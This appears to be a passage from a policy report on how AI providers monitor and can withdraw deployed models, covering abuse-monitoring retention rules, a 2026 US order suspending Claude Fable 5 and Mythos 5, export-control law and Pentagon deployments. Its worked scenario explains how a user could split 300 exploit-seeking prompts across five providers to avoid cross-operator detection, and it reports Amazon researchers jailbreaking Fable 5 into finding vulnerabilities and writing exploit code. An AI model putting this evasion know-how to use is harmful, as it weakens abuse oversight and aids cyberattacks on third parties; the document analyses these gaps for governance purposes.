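Large customers with a dedicated Microsoft account team can apply for "modified abuse monitoring". If Microsoft agrees, it stops storing their prompts for human review, and no employee reads them. Customers can confirm this in their Azure settings, where "ContentLogging" should be "false". Automated checks may continue while requests are processed. If these find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can slow down or suspend the account, or ask the customer to accept human review again.

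Amazon stores all traffic to Claude Fable for up to 30 days, so it can search later for a pattern that nobody suspected at the time. Microsoft stores a sample of the traffic to OpenAI's models after its system flags suspicious activity. Customers are likely to prefer Microsoft's method, but it might miss a patient attacker whose individual requests look ordinary.

Amazon's rule for OpenAI's closed models falls between the two. Amazon stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and only automated systems examine it. A harmful prompt that the classifier failed to flag would leave no stored copy. Eligible customers can ask Amazon not to store even the flagged traffic.

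Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry, so Anthropic's rules apply there. A customer with zero data retention needs a separate Azure subscription to use a Fable model.

### A machine nobody outside can watch

On an air-gapped Gemini server, the filters can still work if Google includes them in the software it installs. The model is also trained to refuse some requests. But Google cannot see the prompts, and it will not find out if a filter fails or someone finds a way around it. Even when Google learns of a new jailbreak from another customer, it can't fix the filter on that server until someone brings an update.

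The customer can watch its own users. Their prompts pass through the customer's program before they reach the sealed part of the machine, so the program can record them. An intelligence agency or bank probably already keeps logs of what employees do on sensitive systems. Such records protect the customer against a disloyal employee, but nobody outside would know if the organisation itself decided to use the model for something Google forbids, such as developing a weapon.

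The connected version of Google's product is a partial exception, because Google might notice an unusual amount of activity in the performance measurements it receives. It could not tell from the measurements alone what the activity was.

### One series of prompts by five routes

Suppose a contractor at a manufacturing company wants to break into a rival's computers. Over two days, the contractor sends a model 300 slightly different requests for software that would exploit a flaw in the rival's remote-access system. The filter stops all but three. The company has no exemption from monitoring and does not use EFS.

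If the 300 requests go to Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own API, Anthropic stores them and the answers. Its automated systems should detect hundreds of similar refusals in two days and flag the account, and an approved reviewer can then read the conversations. Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days but can keep flagged conversations longer. It can also close the account and study the three successful prompts to improve the filter.

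On Claude Platform on AWS, the result is the same, because Anthropic handles retained data there under the same rules.

On Bedrock, Amazon stores the requests, possibly across several regions if the customer uses global routing. Amazon's automated systems search them, and its staff may read them. Amazon may email the account's address to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or does not reply. Anthropic does not receive the conversations.

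With a GPT model on Azure, Microsoft's system may detect the repeated refusals and select a sample of requests, which may not include the three that succeeded. An AI model reviews the sample, and a Microsoft employee can read the flagged requests if necessary, but OpenAI sees none of this.

On an air-gapped Gemini server, the company's own logs are the only record. If it keeps none, the only trace of the three answers is on the contractor's computer.

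| Route | Who stores the prompts | Who may read them | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers, usually after a flag | 30 days; longer if flagged or legally required |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | The same Anthropic reviewers | The same |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon staff | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft, for a sample of suspicious traffic | Authorised Microsoft employees, after a flag | No published period in Microsoft's description |
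| Air-gapped Gemini server | The customer, if it keeps logs | Whoever the customer allows | The customer decides |

If the company had accounts on all five services, the contractor could make the series much harder to detect by sending 60 requests through each. Anthropic could connect the 120 sent to its own two services, but Amazon and Microsoft would each see only 60, and nobody outside the company would see the last 60. Anthropic justified storing traffic by saying that software could connect requests across time and accounts. No operator can do that for requests sent to another operator unless the companies exchange information about suspicious customers.

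## Can a developer withdraw a model that runs on someone else's computers?

A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs the model itself or if the company running the model helps. In June 2026 Anthropic removed its two newest models from its own services and from Amazon's cloud on the evening it received a US government order. Two months earlier it had told an appeals court that it had no way to shut down Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

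### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of organisations for defending against cyberattacks. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was needed.

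"Foreign nationals" meant everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered many people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. It did not affect other Claude models.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. With it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to consult the public first. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

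Anthropic could have shut down the models before the letter arrived. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government phoned at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Anthropic thought the flaw behind the demand was minor and left the models running that afternoon until it received a legal order.

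### Why every customer lost access

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A bank in New York, for example, might have one account for thousands of employees, some of them foreign nationals, and the prompts would not show which employees those were. Blocking requests from abroad would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

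Withdrawing a model from one organisation is much easier. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic approved Mythos customers individually, so it knew whose access to end.

### How the models left the clouds

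Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Switching the model off probably took less time than that, because Anthropic's executives talked to the administration about the order before it took effect.

Amazon runs Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic's staff cannot reach the machines, so Anthropic had to ask Amazon for help. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a page on the outage-tracking site IsDown, reproduces a notice in which Amazon wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The copy is marked 1:26 am on 13 June, without a time zone. If that is Coordinated Universal Time, which many status pages use, Amazon posted the notice at 9:26 pm on 12 June in Washington. That would match the date of Reuters' one-line news brief, *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

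Bedrock customers normally get far more warning. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* listed the model's end of life as no earlier than 9 June 2027, following a "legacy" period of at least six months. But Amazon switched the model off three days after launch.

GitHub (2026), Microsoft's site for sharing and writing code, suspended Fable 5 in all versions of its Copilot assistant the same day. There is no published suspension time for Microsoft Foundry or Google's cloud, but Anthropic's post of 30 June listed both among the places where it would restore access. Anthropic runs Claude on Foundry itself, so it could have switched the models off there without Microsoft's help. In June, Google itself ran the only version of Claude it sold, so Anthropic presumably had to ask Google, as it had asked Amazon. Older Claude models stayed available, and Virtualization Review's *As Fable, Mythos Flounder from Feds,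 Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) describes Microsoft promoting them on Foundry at the end of the month.

Amazon's quick response does not prove that a cloud company would always comply. Lutnick had addressed the letter to Anthropic, but no large American company would want to keep serving a model the government considered dangerous. A partner might be slower to remove a profitable model if the developer's reason was a commercial dispute or a safety concern that the partner did not share. Without the hosting contracts, it is impossible to know whether the partner would have to agree.

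Switching off access also does not remove the weights from the partner's machines. Fable 5 was working on Bedrock again on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the controls, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Amazon probably kept its copies throughout, although a day might have been enough to deliver new ones.

### Amazon's report to the government

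Amazon also played a part in the events that led to the order. In the days after the launch, its researchers tested Fable 5 and found a way to prompt it past its safeguards, so that the model identified software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reported the findings to Anthropic.

On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cite two sources familiar with Amazon. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report carried by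 Arab News, cites its own source for Jassy's involvement. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

The government has not confirmed this account. When a member of Congress asked, Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not share the details. Anthropic's account supports part of the press reports, since the company says the order came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' report.

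People who had seen the evidence disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who heads the company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Most of the public evidence favours Anthropic, though Anthropic also supplied most of it.

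Amazon could have found the flaw as an ordinary customer, because the technique involved only prompts. Its position probably mattered more in Washington, where officials had reason to take seriously a warning from a company that sells the model and is one of the developer's largest investors.

### Trusted partners and the return on 1 July

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of organisations, which Anthropic described as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that these organisations no longer needed a licence for themselves or their foreign employees, and that Anthropic's own foreign staff could use the model again. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

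The list also solved the problem that had forced Anthropic to cut everyone off. Anthropic now had to check only which organisation a request came from, not the sender's nationality. This worked for Mythos 5, which had few customers. Fable 5 was open to the general public, and a list would have kept nearly everyone out.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The reasons in Lutnick's letter, quoted by 9to5Mac, included Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks in the models, report "malicious activity" and work with the government on protocols for future releases. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on 1 July. Customers of the three large clouds got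 access soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. At the government's request, it initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so it had no public model to withdraw. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they do not cooperate before release.

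### When do weights on a foreign server count as an export?

American export rules cover technology and software as well as physical goods. A company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the United States. It also makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

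Copying weights to a server abroad fits the first definition. If Amazon sends a copy of Claude from Virginia to a data centre in Frankfurt, the file leaves the country. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving a foreign employee access to the weights is probably a release of technology too.

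However, an export needs a licence only if a rule requires one, and the rule written for weights no longer exists. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a classification, numbered 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies would have needed a licence to export such weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

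So the copy in Frankfurt is an export, but it apparently needs no licence in ordinary circumstances. But BIS may require one for any item under its authority if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick relied partly on this power in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS could presumably send a similar letter about any closed model at any time.

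It is much less clear that a foreign user exports anything by sending prompts to a server in Virginia. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote use, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power. Lutnick assumed in his letter that BIS already had it.

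The government might argue that distillation makes access to a model nearly as good as a release. The Harvard essay replies that the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled people can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests instead that individual answers could count as technology if they help someone build a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. That argument would more easily justify blocking particular answers than blocking all foreign users.

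Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order thrown out, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Members of Congress had already told the Commerce Department that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

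The November rule may affect sealed deployments more through their chips than through their weights. Sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A company that shipped a new Gemini server to a Singaporean government agency would probably need a licence for the GPUs inside, though not for the weights on its drives. An American cloud company could put the same GPUs in its own Singapore data centre without a licence if it met reporting requirements.

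### Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir and cleared for information up to the "secret" level. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* calls Claude the first large language model known to operate inside classified systems. Claude Gov, Anthropic's national security version, also ran on Amazon's classified clouds.

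After US special forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela on 3 January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether this was true, which alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic denies that the executive meant to object to the operation. The question is weak evidence that Anthropic could not see the logs, since it would not have needed to ask if it had access to them.

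Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use, which Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier without disrupting military operations and to keep the models available for as long as required.

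President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic was interfering in how the military could use its technology in sensitive operations, in effect claiming a veto over them.

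Anthropic sued in March. In April it told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on classified military networks, Newsday reported from the filing. Anthropic could not see into these systems or technically control the model there, and it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

By then, a federal judge in San Francisco had ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case, and the administration had removed the label there. The Washington court, however, refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the appeal, and set oral argument for 19 May. Meanwhile, Anthropic could work with other agencies but could not take new Pentagon contracts. It was still fighting the designation in mid-June, when the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

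Anthropic had an interest in telling the court that it was powerless, but lying would have been a serious risk because the Pentagon could inspect its own networks and show the court any remote connection it found. The claim is also plausible because Anthropic has no access to Bedrock even on Amazon's ordinary commercial cloud, and a classified network is more isolated.

The filing answers only part of the Pentagon's complaint, however. A contract can give a company a veto that it has no technical means of enforcing, and Anthropic did insist on two contractual limits. A developer can also influence a model before delivery. For example, Claude may refuse some requests because of its training, even on a classified network and without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

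Anthropic replied to this kind of worry by saying that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. This suggests that new versions reach the classified networks as separate deliveries, and that the Pentagon or its contractor decides whether to install them. Anthropic could not change the running copy the way it changed Fable 5's filters in June, even to fix a dangerous fault. It could refuse to supply newer versions, but the old one would keep working. To withdraw that copy, Anthropic would have to persuade Palantir or Amazon to switch it off, and both have their own contracts with the government.

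In June the government relied on Anthropic's ability to interfere with a deployed model, a possibility it had treated as a danger in the spring. A similar letter about a model on isolated machines abroad would not have had the same effect, because Anthropic could not have switched the model off.

### How soon could a developer stop each kind of deployment?

The ranking assumes that the developer wants to stop the model and that the customer would rather keep it.

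| Rank | Arrangement | How the developer could stop the model | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's own API | Switch off access | Minutes to hours | Documented: under five hours in June 2026, including talks with the government |
| 2 | Connected sealed machine | Stop approving the machine | About 30 minutes | The automatic shutdown is documented; its use to withdraw a model is inferred |
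| 3 | Partner-operated cloud | Ask the partner to switch off access | Hours, if the partner agrees | Documented once, on Bedrock; what happens if a partner refuses is unknown |
| 4 | Air-gapped sealed machine | Wait for the software to expire, or collect the machine | Probably weeks or longer | Google says it cannot shut these systems down remotely; the rest is inferred |
| 5 | Licensed copy | End the licence and demand deletion | Days on paper, with no way to force it | Mistral's terms are documented; whether customers would comply is unknown |

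The first row also covers services that a developer operates on a partner's cloud, such as Claude on Foundry. The partner controls the hardware, but Anthropic can stop answering requests without anyone's permission.

A developer can withdraw a model more easily from a connected sealed machine than from a partner's cloud because it does not need anyone's agreement. Google's connected servers shut down after 30 minutes without contact, so Google could presumably stop one by no longer approving its attestation. The customer could not keep the model running without breaking the seal.

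Withdrawing a model from a partner's cloud can be just as fast, but the June case is the only good test, and Anthropic had a government order to show Amazon. OpenAI might find it harder to remove a model from Azure. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, and the published summaries of the contract do not appear to include a right for OpenAI to recall one.

To withdraw a model from an air-gapped machine, the developer has to wait for any expiry date to pass or collect the hardware, which is possible only if the customer lets the developer's staff in. The same applies to the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's networks if Anthropic's filing is accurate, and presumably to the OpenAI model on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos.

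A licensed copy is the hardest for a developer to withdraw, even though an honest customer might delete it within Mistral's seven-day deadline, sooner than Google could collect an air-gapped server. A dishonest customer could certify that it had deleted the file but keep it, and nothing in the file would stop it from running. A customer who refused to return an air-gapped server would have one working model on one set of hardware, while a licensed customer could copy the model to as many machines as it liked.
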